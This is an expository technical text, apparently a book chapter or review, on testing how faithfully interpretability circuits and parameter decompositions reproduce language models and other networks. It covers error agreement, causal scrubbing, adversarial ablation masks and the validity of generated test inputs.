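Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst IOI sentences often involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst cases with free pairing fit this description, but four of those six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin with different corrupted inputs. The remaining four of the ten involve basketballs. Grouping all million pairs by object gives better evidence. In the highest percentiles, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, but also on some other objects and combinations of object and place.

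The ten bad pairs listed for the original pairing also support the pattern. They contain ten different clean sentences, and seven of these mention a kiss or a necklace. Since these are two of eight possible objects, we would expect only two or three such sentences by chance. These failures are also more serious than the ones involving "them". After a prompt in which Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob then gives away a necklace, the network's top token is "Stephen" and the circuit's is "Jacob", by a wide margin.

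In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function called "image" with a parameter called "file". The circuit tends to answer "file", which doesn't appear in the clean prompt. Each corrupted input appears in a thousand pairs, so these seven are closer to one failure than to seven separate ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not statistically confirm any general explanation of which docstring prompts the circuit does badly on. With the original pairing, the circuit usually names the wrong parameter of the right function.

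As you would expect, in the greater-than circuit's worst cases the clean year ends in a high number, such as 94, which leaves only five valid answers, and the corrupted year ends in 01, which leaves 98. If the network spread its probability evenly over the five and the circuit over the 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3. With the original pairing, the worst cases are different and much milder. After "1520 to 15", the network's top predictions are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. The circuit's predictions are also later years, but it doesn't seem to reproduce the network's bias toward round numbers.

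### Does the circuit make the network's mistakes?

A circuit that always gives the right answer will nearly always agree with a network that is nearly always right. To check whether the circuit also explains the network, we can test it on prompts that the network gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* for IOI, docstring and several larger tasks. They left out greater-than because GPT-2 small made no errors on that task for a circuit to reproduce.

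For IOI, they generated 100,000 prompts, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong one of the two names on 884. They then ran four circuits on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the network got right, and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the network. Wang and colleagues had found one of the circuits by hand, and three algorithms (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning) found the others. All three algorithms were set to match the network's whole output distribution, including on prompts where the network is wrong.

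| IOI circuit | Mean ablation: agreement when the network is right | When it is wrong | Resample ablation: agreement when the network is right | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

This barely shows in an overall average. Under mean ablation, the circuit found by hand agrees with the network on about 98.8% of all prompts. The rule "always choose the name that appears once" would agree on 99.1% without reproducing any of the network's errors.

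Prompts that the network gets wrong are therefore a good place to look for counterexamples. They make up less than 1% of the prompts but about 60% of this circuit's disagreements under mean ablation. A tester needs the correct answers to identify them.

One less damaging explanation for the gap is that the network may be unsure on the prompts it gets wrong, so that any small change flips its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by matching each error with a correct answer on which the network's preference was about equally weak. Under mean ablation, the circuit found by hand still agreed with the network on 94.9% of the matched correct answers, compared with 14.8% of the errors. Uncertainty explains more of the gap in other tasks. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its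 errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers on which the model's preference was similarly weak.

Another possible explanation, that the algorithms are given too few errors, seems incomplete. In Gemma-2 2B, 38% of the examples used to find a circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. For ACDC on IOI, giving errors half of the total weight raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

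Not every circuit shows this gap. On docstring, where the network is wrong on 35% of prompts, the EAP-IG circuit under mean ablation matched 69.4% of the network's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. A small gap can also reflect poor overall agreement. Switching the hand-found docstring circuit from mean to resample ablation narrowed its gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

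### Adding what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the hand-found IOI circuit, which consists of 26 attention heads, each kept only at a particular position in the sentence. They searched 3,574 possible additions and chose 63. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, agreement on the errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same structure, agreement on the errors was between 17% and 41%.

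The larger circuit gained 137 errors and lost 106 correct answers. Overall agreement therefore rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, although the circuit more than tripled in size. Someone judging by average agreement would probably reject the additions as useless.

The added heads also show how the object in the sentence can change the name the network gives. For example, the network wrongly completed "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The published circuit contains heads that suppress the repeated name. Some of the added heads carry information from the object word to these heads, which can weaken the suppression. Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been a snack, and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 newly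 matched errors.

This may partly explain why uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found such large differences between objects. The object affects which name scores higher, through heads that the published circuit omits. The experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters, so the romantic explanation remains a guess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a circuit should have to reproduce the network's specific errors, but that doing so doesn't prove the circuit works the same way as the network.

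### Other versions of the same task

A tester can also keep the task and change how the prompt is written. In the published account, the IOI circuit's algorithm is to find the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that's left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. In one kind, John and Mary go to a store, Mary is happy, and the network must name the person John gives a drink to. The extra clause about Mary means that both names appear twice, so the algorithm discards both and has nothing to output. In another kind, Mary appears three times.

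They ran the network and the unmodified circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and scored each on how much it favored the right name, measured as that name's logit minus the other name's. Faithfulness is the circuit's score divided by the network's, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Prompts | Network | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
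| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The algorithm should have failed on prompts that repeat both names, but the circuit did better than the full network. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit includes the paths that carry information about the second "John" to its heads, but not the paths that do so for the second "Mary". Mean ablation removes the information about "Mary", so the heads suppress only "John", which happens to be correct. In the full network, both repetitions affect the heads, which makes the network less confident.

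Nainani and colleagues added ten edges to the original 110 so that the circuit could also register the second "Mary", and another ten for the third. They emphasize that the new circuits reuse all 26 of the original heads, which they see as a sign that the circuit generalizes well. The heads do seem to be the same, but the original circuit is a poor surrogate on these prompts, and the new one is only slightly better when "Mary" appears twice. Its faithfulness is then 0.77, which is nearly as far below 1 as the original circuit's was above it.

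*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found the same kind of excess in a different circuit, which learns how labels are used from examples in the prompt. Under resample ablation, the final set of 189 heads had a margin of 0.89 on one kind of label, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. Like the circuits that fail to copy GPT-2's errors, this circuit leaves out something that makes the full network perform worse. A test that only checks whether the circuit performs the task well enough will miss this.

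In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a larger test with four tasks and three models, including Llama-3.1 8B. They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, differing in wording, complexity or subject matter, and used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each variant in each model. They then tested whether circuits transferred between pairs of variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

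Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The largest drops came in a task where the model reads which object is in which box and must recall what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Sequence-completion circuits transferred in every pair. A circuit can fail this test by a small but measurable amount, so the counts don't mean that most circuits become much less faithful on a new variant.

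Testing on a mixture of variants can also mislead. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and looked for a single circuit in Llama. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, roughly matching or beating the circuits found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of these separate circuits, so its high scores didn't mean that the model handles both tasks in the same way.

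Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about whether a verb should be singular or plural. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates formed two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. One circuit, found on one sentence, pushed the prediction for another sentence toward the wrong verb form. Wu et al. doubt that anyone can find one circuit for a whole task, because the possible templates are unlimited.

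Some circuits do better. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also studied agreement between subjects and verbs. Its circuit worked on other templates, natural sentences and 36 pairs of new verb forms. It still worked after most small changes to the sentence, but failed when an adverb was placed just before the verb. Reporting this specific exception is more useful than reporting only a lower average, because readers then know when not to rely on the circuit.

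### How much can one prompt show?

A circuit can match the network on one prompt by coincidence. Wu and colleagues compare this to two curves that cross at one point but may be far apart everywhere else. They measured unfaithfulness, which is how far the faithfulness score is from 1. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but adding more edges raised it to around 80 before it came down again. The small circuit happened to land near the right value and hadn't captured more of the network than the larger one.

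Wu and colleagues are equally wary of terrible scores on single prompts. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the network's, so the score can become very large when the network's effect is close to zero. Suppose that changing a noun from plural to singular shifts the network's preference between two verbs by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. Unfaithfulness is then 20, though the two effects differ by only 0.2. They found that the most extreme scores usually came from prompts like this, and that the actual gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller on those prompts.

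This objection doesn't apply to the divergences that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured, because KL divergence doesn't divide by the size of the network's effect. But KL divergence grows without limit as the circuit's probability for a likely token approaches zero, and Wu and colleagues sometimes got infinite values because the computer had rounded a tiny probability down to zero. So before reading much into a huge divergence, it is worth checking whether the circuit and the network have different top tokens. One prompt on which they differ is enough to refute the claim that the two always choose the same token.

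### Predicting failures by reading the circuit

The tests so far compare the circuit's outputs with the network's, so they would work just as well on a circuit that nobody understood. Gao and colleagues instead read a circuit to work out which inputs should fool the full network, and then tried those inputs.

The circuit comes from a weight-sparse model trained on Python code. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Another head compares this average with a threshold, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above it.

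A mechanism like this should fail in predictable ways. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A ten-token prompt with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, so the model closes one. With two opening brackets, the average is 0.2, and it closes two. But if the two-bracket prompt grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close only one. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list should make the model close two brackets instead of one.

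Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full model. In long lists, the errors also varied with the strength of the signal that carries the average, as the explanation implies.

This is a harder test than comparing outputs, because the explanation has to be right and has to hold on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. The rest of the network, which the circuit doesn't describe, also has to leave the mistake uncorrected. An unusual mistake made by both circuit and network is stronger evidence than another correct answer, because many different mechanisms could produce the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the IOI circuits lacked this kind of agreement.

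The test is meant to find inputs on which the network is wrong and the circuit explains why, whereas a search for counterexamples is meant to find inputs on which the two disagree. A circuit can pass this test and still have many counterexamples. Two correct predictions from one circuit are also too few to show how often such predictions succeed.

The long-list trick also worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness isn't limited to sparse models. But it also means someone could have guessed, without reading any circuit, that long lists would cause errors. The link between the errors and the internal signal is better evidence for this particular explanation.

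A replication on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but also presents evidence that these circuits don't reflect how the model computes its answers. Gao and colleagues say that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one. Wu and colleagues studied the same family of models on the task of closing a string with the right quotation mark, and compared circuits for different kinds of code, such as a print statement and a function call. In one sparse model, two such circuits shared on average only 31% of their combined edges, compared with 37% in a dense model of similar quality. A prediction based on one of these circuits may therefore fail when the same task appears in a different kind of code.

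## Should the test also search over what is removed from the network?

A circuit test usually removes all the components outside the circuit at once and then varies the input. The tester could also remove only half of these components, or just one, or turn some of them down to 40% of their normal strength. Each choice gives a slightly different surrogate. If these components don't matter on an input, all of the surrogates should match the original network on that input.

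The search can therefore cover ablations as well as inputs. Let m be a list of masks, numbers from 0 to 1 that set how much of each component to keep. The task becomes

maximize D(f(x), g(x, m)) over x in X and m in M(x),

where M(x) contains every combination of masks that the claim allows on x. A circuit test with zero ablation tries only one combination, in which every mask outside the circuit is 0. Resample ablation lets the tester vary the replacement values, but it still replaces everything outside the circuit.

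### Two components that cancel

Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever its output is above zero. On one input, component A adds 5 to the output, component B subtracts 5, and the rest of the network adds 2.

| Components kept | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | yes |
| Neither | 2 | yes |
| Only A | 7 | yes |
| Only B | −3 | no |

Removing A alone reverses the answer, but removing A and B together leaves it unchanged. A tester who tries only the joint removal may wrongly conclude that neither component matters.

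With masks a and b, the output is 2 + 5(a − b). If the tester draws both masks at random between 0 and 1, the answer changes in 18% of draws, so two dozen draws will almost certainly reveal the problem.

Random masks do much worse when the effect is spread over many components. For example, a network's output might be 2, with 100 components each adding 0.1 and another 100 each subtracting 0.1. Random masks leave the two groups nearly balanced, so the output falls below zero in only about one draw in two million. Removing only the 100 positive components, however, lowers the output to −8. A search that follows the gradient of the output with respect to the masks finds this combination almost immediately.

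### Which swaps does an explanation permit?

*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs. The explanation must specify which parts of the network matter and what feature of the input each one represents.

In one example, the input contains three numbers. According to the explanation, component A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, and D combines the two into "at least one is above 3". The third number and component C don't matter. This explanation permits two kinds of swap:

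- **Swaps between inputs that share a feature.** The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one of these inputs can replace its activation on the other.
- **Swaps of anything that doesn't matter.** C's activation can come from any input. The second and third numbers that feed into A can also come from any input, because A should depend only on the first.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run, starting at the output and working backward. For each part that matters, it picks a random dataset input that agrees with the original input on that part's feature, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. For parts that don't matter, it picks any dataset input at random. In one of Redwood Research's tests, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

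The score compares three average losses, where a higher loss means worse predictions:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_swapped) / (L_shuffled − L_network).

L_network is the network's ordinary loss, L_swapped is its loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is its loss when the tester randomly shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. With losses of 0.1, 1.1 and 4.1, the explanation scores 75%. A score of 100% means the swaps did not raise the average loss.

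Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In their explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The explanation recovered 88% of the loss when they added details about how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they added details about the third head instead, and 72% when they added both. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it can fail in more ways.

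They also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35%. They raised the score to 86% by letting information travel along more paths, for example by allowing the model to match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

### When the average hides a mistake

A high score doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial examples with known answers. They found that it could accept a false explanation when the swaps improved the predictions on some inputs and worsened them on others. For instance, if the network's loss is 1 on each of two inputs and the swaps change the losses to 0.2 and 1.8, the average is still 1 and the score is 100%.

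This kind of cancellation occurs between inputs rather than between components. The tester can avoid it by measuring the KL divergence from the network's original output on each input. KL divergence is never negative, so its values on different inputs can't cancel out.

Redwood Research describes two more ways for a false explanation to score well. One is to leave out components that suppress a useful rule. The network may need these components on inputs where the rule fails, but they make its predictions worse where the rule works. The IOI circuit benefited from such an omission when it outperformed GPT-2 on prompts that repeated both names.

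Swapping in activations from other inputs can also make the network seem more accurate than the original, because it can reduce noise. If two parts of the network always add the same random error, with a variance of 1 each, the sum of their errors has a variance of 4. Taking the two parts' activations from two unrelated inputs makes the errors independent, which lowers the variance of the sum to 2.

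As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add whatever the explanation left out, choosing the additions that change the score most. In the noise example, the adversary would add that the two errors are correlated. The test would then take both errors from the same input, and the artificial improvement would disappear. Each addition rules out some swaps, so the adversary is in effect choosing among the swaps that the original explanation permits and keeping those that make it look worst. This is fair because no permitted swap should matter if the explanation is right. A still harsher test would replace random sampling with a search for the single worst swap.

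A few months after publication, one of the method's authors had come to doubt that anyone could interpret the scores, writing of results like 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to think an explanation that scored 95% was basically correct, but he couldn't tell whether explanations with lower scores had small gaps or were useless. He suggested using the score to find explanations, then judging them by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

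In a later review, one author still considered the measure the most reasonable available, but said its main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research. He thought few others had adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the measure had worked reasonably well on toy models, and that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up under it.

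### Splitting the weights into removable parts

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation that somebody has already written. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead use removal to find the parts in the first place. Their method splits each of the network's weight matrices W into a sum of simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

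Each uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. For example, with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), the input (2, 7) gives the output (0, 6). Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave over, and training keeps it small.

A second network estimates the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input. A g of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay. A g of 0 means that the tester can remove any amount of it, in combination with any other removals, without affecting the output. The mask is

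m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.4, the mask can take any value from 0.4 to 1, and if g is 0, it can take any value at all. The method multiplies each subcomponent by its mask, runs the network with the resulting weights and compares the output with the original.

Training lowers both the difference between the outputs and the total causal importance. Lowering the total importance favors marking as many subcomponents as possible as unimportant, but marking one that matters makes the outputs differ. In the example with A and B, both must have an importance of 1, even though removing them together changes nothing.

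The 2025 method draws each r at random, so every combination of masks has some chance of coming up, but that chance can be tiny, as in the case with 200 components. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method only on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add an adversary that searches for the worst masks by gradient ascent on the KL divergence. It adjusts the values of r instead of the input, and clips them to the range 0 to 1. Training weights the random and adversarial masks equally. This resembles the repair loops for automata and trees, except that the counterexample is a combination of masks, and training then changes the subcomponents or their importance.

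Starting the adversary from scratch for every batch of text would be slow, so training carries the adversary's values of r over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch. This shortcut could let the adversary get stuck at a weak set of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate the finished decomposition with a new adversary that takes more steps.

They use an extreme example to show why removing every unimportant component at once is too weak a test. For each training input, someone makes up a component whose weights give the network's output on that input, and marks it as important only for that input. One more component makes the total equal the network's real weights. Removing all the unimportant components then leaves only the one made up for the current input, so the outputs match perfectly. But anyone could build this lookup table without examining how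 the network works. The test would expose it by leaving some of the unimportant components in place.

The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another, keeping both sets should preserve both outputs. Without this property, explanations for single prompts might not combine into an explanation of the network.

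### How far does the adversary get?

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were in use after training. On average, 205 were important at each position in the text. That leaves nearly 9,800 that a tester should be able to remove in any combination. Even if each one could only be on or off, there would be more than 10^2,900 combinations.

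Without an adversary, the match is reasonable. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 with only the important subcomponents. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

They then ran the adversary on 128 sequences of 512 tokens each. The last column below converts the divergence to the probability that the masked model would give a token if the original model gave it probability 1.

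| Adversary's steps | KL divergence | Probability remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | about 10^−11 |
| 320 | 40.2 | about 3 × 10^−18 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher than that, so it must be giving almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. A tester who stopped at 20 steps would have missed this. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, so only a proof covering every allowed mask could show how high it can get.

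Training against the adversary did help. Bushnaq and colleagues trained another decomposition the same way but without the adversarial masks, and its predictions were worse, especially when nearly all of the unimportant subcomponents were removed. They also found that an adversary could make the output of decompositions trained without adversarial masks worse than random. The last two rows of the table show that training against the adversary didn't eliminate this problem.

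### Six subcomponents or 150?

The adversary can also change how large a circuit appears. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps this prediction, once with sampled masks and once without.

| Masks used to choose the set | Subcomponents | "her", others removed | "her", random masks | "her", adversarial masks |
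|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sampled | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. But an adversary that took only four steps destroyed the prediction of "her". Trying similar prompts wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six can produce the answer but leave out most of the computation behind it, including whatever stops other parts of the model from making different words more likely. Choosing the set with random masks alone produced 14 subcomponents, which failed against the adversary just as badly.

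They repeated the comparison on the text "< u , v", where the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The search without sampled masks kept 14 subcomponents, and the search with an adversary kept 158. Again, the set of 14 worked when they removed everything else but failed completely under adversarial masks.

An experiment with the larger set, of 158 subcomponents, gives more direct evidence. Some of these subcomponents produce the output of one attention layer. Removing them from the original model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the set lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but leaves it near 1 when everything outside the set is also removed. The usual test would therefore suggest that this layer's output is unnecessary, even though the original model depends on it heavily.

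Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects any method that selects part of a network without using an adversary, which would include much of the research on circuits. Their examples support the concern, but they come from a few prompts in one small model and involve subcomponents rather than the attention heads and connections that make up most published circuits.

The search that found six subcomponents also penalized importance about 11 times as heavily as the search that found 150, so it would have kept fewer anyway. For the bracket, the penalty was only twice as heavy, so comparing 14 with 158 is fairer.

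Both searches also rewarded a high probability for the right token rather than a match with the original model's probabilities. This is why the set of 150 gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when everything else is removed, although the model gives it 0.586. The KL divergence between those outputs is at least 2.4. The adversary made the set more complete, but a surrogate that predicts the model's probabilities would require a new search with a different objective.

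### Is complete robustness too much to ask?

Bushnaq and colleagues want their decomposition to be more robust and believe it can be, but they argue that it shouldn't have to withstand every possible mask. A network can contain more circuits than neurons, and the circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise to the output. Normally this noise mostly cancels out. But an adversary could remove every unused circuit whose noise is positive and keep every one whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up and changes the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues would still like to count the unused circuits as unimportant.

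This is the same arithmetic as in the example with 200 components, where the right masks lowered the output by 10. To tell whether those masks expose a real mistake, we have to try them on other inputs. If the same 100 components are positive on every input, the masks lower the output by 10 every time, and an explanation that leaves those components out omits a systematic effect. If the signs vary at random between inputs, masks tuned to one input typically shift the output on another by only about 1, in either direction.

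Bushnaq and colleagues use this difference in their evaluation by making the adversary use the same r for a subcomponent on every sequence in the batch. In the example with random signs, the best masks for 128 inputs together would lower the output by only 0.7 on average, while with fixed signs they would still lower it by 10. Sharing the masks therefore filters out most of the noise and keeps the systematic faults.

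However, the divergences of 25 and 40 come from an adversary already under this restriction, so noise on individual inputs doesn't obviously explain them. The adversary could still adjust tens of thousands of subcomponents, and may have found masks that suited that batch. Trying the same masks on new text would help to settle this. If the divergence stayed high, the decomposition would have a systematic fault, and if it dropped sharply, the adversary would mostly have been exploiting noise.

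Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that the finely tuned masks an adversary finds might never come up in practice. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter in texts about biology, and there's no reason for that choice to match the noise on a legal document. This argument is convincing when people choose what to remove because of what it means, but less so when an optimizer chooses, because an optimizer can exploit noise as the adversary does. Bushnaq and colleagues also accept that the unused circuits slightly affect the output, and that a description without them is only mostly faithful.

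Extreme masks may also put the network into states that no input would produce. Redwood Research object to zero and mean ablation for this reason. They prefer swaps because the network produces each swapped activation on some input, even if the combination is new. A failure under extreme masks could therefore be due to the unusual state rather than to a component that matters in normal operation.

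The result also depends on how the tester divides the network. If A and B always work together, it may make more sense to treat them as one component, which contributes nothing and is safe to remove. The problem appears only when the tester separates them. Bushnaq and colleagues group related subcomponents after training, and point out that testing them separately is stricter than testing the groups.

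A claim that some components don't matter should therefore come with a stated set of ablations, just as a claim of agreement needs an input domain. If someone plans to edit the model by hand, the set might contain every group of related subcomponents they could plausibly remove. If software will choose the edits, the set should include any mask that a gradient search can find.

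## Should the search be limited to realistic inputs?

The widest input domain is everything the network accepts. For a classifier of handwritten digits, that could be every grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, about 10^1,888 images. MNIST, the standard collection of such digits, has 60,000 training images. Training shapes the network's outputs on digits and similar images but leaves its outputs on everything else largely to chance, and there is no reason to expect a simpler model to reproduce those. An unrestricted search therefore nearly always finds a disagreement, often on an image that means nothing to people, like many of the controversial images that started as noise.

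Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, describe a classifier of animal pictures that assigns an animal label even when the picture shows a car. If the network labels the car "horse" and the surrogate labels it "dog", the disagreement is weak evidence of how well the surrogate describes the network on animals. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. A valid input doesn't have to be realistic, since people can still recognize a dog in a heavily edited photo.

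Most research on validity comes from work on programs that search for a network's mistakes. These programs usually change an image with a known label, and the result is useful only if the label still applies. One of them, Sinvad, produced pictures of house numbers. People judged 90% of the pictures valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. The other valid pictures are useless for testing accuracy, but they would still be good tests of a surrogate, because comparing its output with the network's doesn't require a label.

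### Templates and small changes

The simplest way to keep a search realistic is to restrict it to a template. If a sentence has slots for two names, a place and an object, and each slot has a list of suitable words, every combination is readable. A grammar does the same with rules, for example by generating only balanced brackets.

A search limited to a template can't find disagreements on inputs the template excludes. Nainani and colleagues showed that the IOI circuit does better than the full network on prompts that repeat both names. The original IOI template never repeats both, so a search within it could not have found those prompts.

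Templates are harder to write for images. The program DeepJanus describes a handwritten digit by the control points of its curves and moves those points. Riccio and Tonella found that people judged all of its handwritten digits valid. For photographs of house numbers, it produced black-and-white outlines, and only 61% were valid. Riccio and Tonella found no good description of this kind for more complex photographs.

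Another approach is to make only small changes to real inputs. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to images, produced 96% to 100% valid images in the same study. Larger changes are more likely to produce invalid images. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* used an automated checker to classify the output of three programs and found 42% of it invalid on average. When DeepXplore covered parts of handwritten digits with small patches, the checker rejected over 90% of the results. Rewarding a search for activating new neurons, as DeepXplore does, may also favor invalid images, which scored at least as high as valid ones on measures of neuron activation in 72% of comparisons.

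A search that only adds faint noise to the starting images won't produce a seven with a crossbar if none of those images shows one. For text, it is unclear what counts as a small change, because readers notice every changed word and one word can reverse the meaning.

### Searching inside a face generator

A search can also adjust an image generator's input numbers instead of the pixels, as DiffGAN does. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used a face generator to compare six networks as models of how people see faces. The networks had the same architecture but different training. One had learned to name objects, two to identify people, and two to compress and reconstruct pictures of faces. The sixth had learned to take a computer-generated face and recover the numbers that produced it.

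The generator, the Basel Face Model, builds a three-dimensional face from numbers describing its shape and surface. The search adjusted 398 of these numbers. The distance between a network's internal representations of two faces was used to predict how dissimilar the faces would look to people. The search treated each network in turn as the true model of human judgment and looked for pairs of faces on which its predictions would differ most from those of whichever other network came closest to matching them. It followed gradients from the networks back through the image to the 398 numbers, keeping each number within two standard deviations of the average face.

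Ninety people then arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. Thirty saw random faces, 30 saw pairs chosen to range evenly from identical to very different, and 30 saw the optimized faces. On the first two sets, no network predicted people's judgments significantly better than all the others. On the optimized faces, the network that had learned to recover the generator's numbers predicted them better than the other five, and it did so again on a second optimized set.

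The search therefore found informative disagreements using only images of faces. But the winning network had trained on images from the same generator and learned to recover the numbers that the search adjusted. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favored it, and plan to repeat the test with other generators. A surrogate fitted to images from the generator used in the search could have the same advantage.

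The limit of two standard deviations on each number also allows very atypical faces. A random face from the model typically lies about 20 standard deviations from the average face, because small differences in 398 numbers add up. A face with every number at its limit lies about 40 standard deviations away. None of its numbers is extreme, but its probability density under the model is about 10^259 times lower than that of a typical face.

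A stricter method, called truncation, moves the whole list toward the average:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w is the original list, w̄ is the average list and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller ψ gives more typical images. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried this on handwritten digits. People judged 11 of 25 images valid without truncation and 20 of 25 with ψ at 0.6, but a measure of the images' variety fell from 0.194 to 0.152. At 0.5, variety fell further and only 17 were valid. These samples are small, but they show why a tester can't simply keep lowering ψ.

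How realistic the inputs look also depends on the generator. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generator and had 364 people judge the images. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, did best on pizzas and worst on house numbers. With larger changes to the numbers fed to the generator, both judges accepted all 73 of the pizza images but only 22 of the 95 house-number images.

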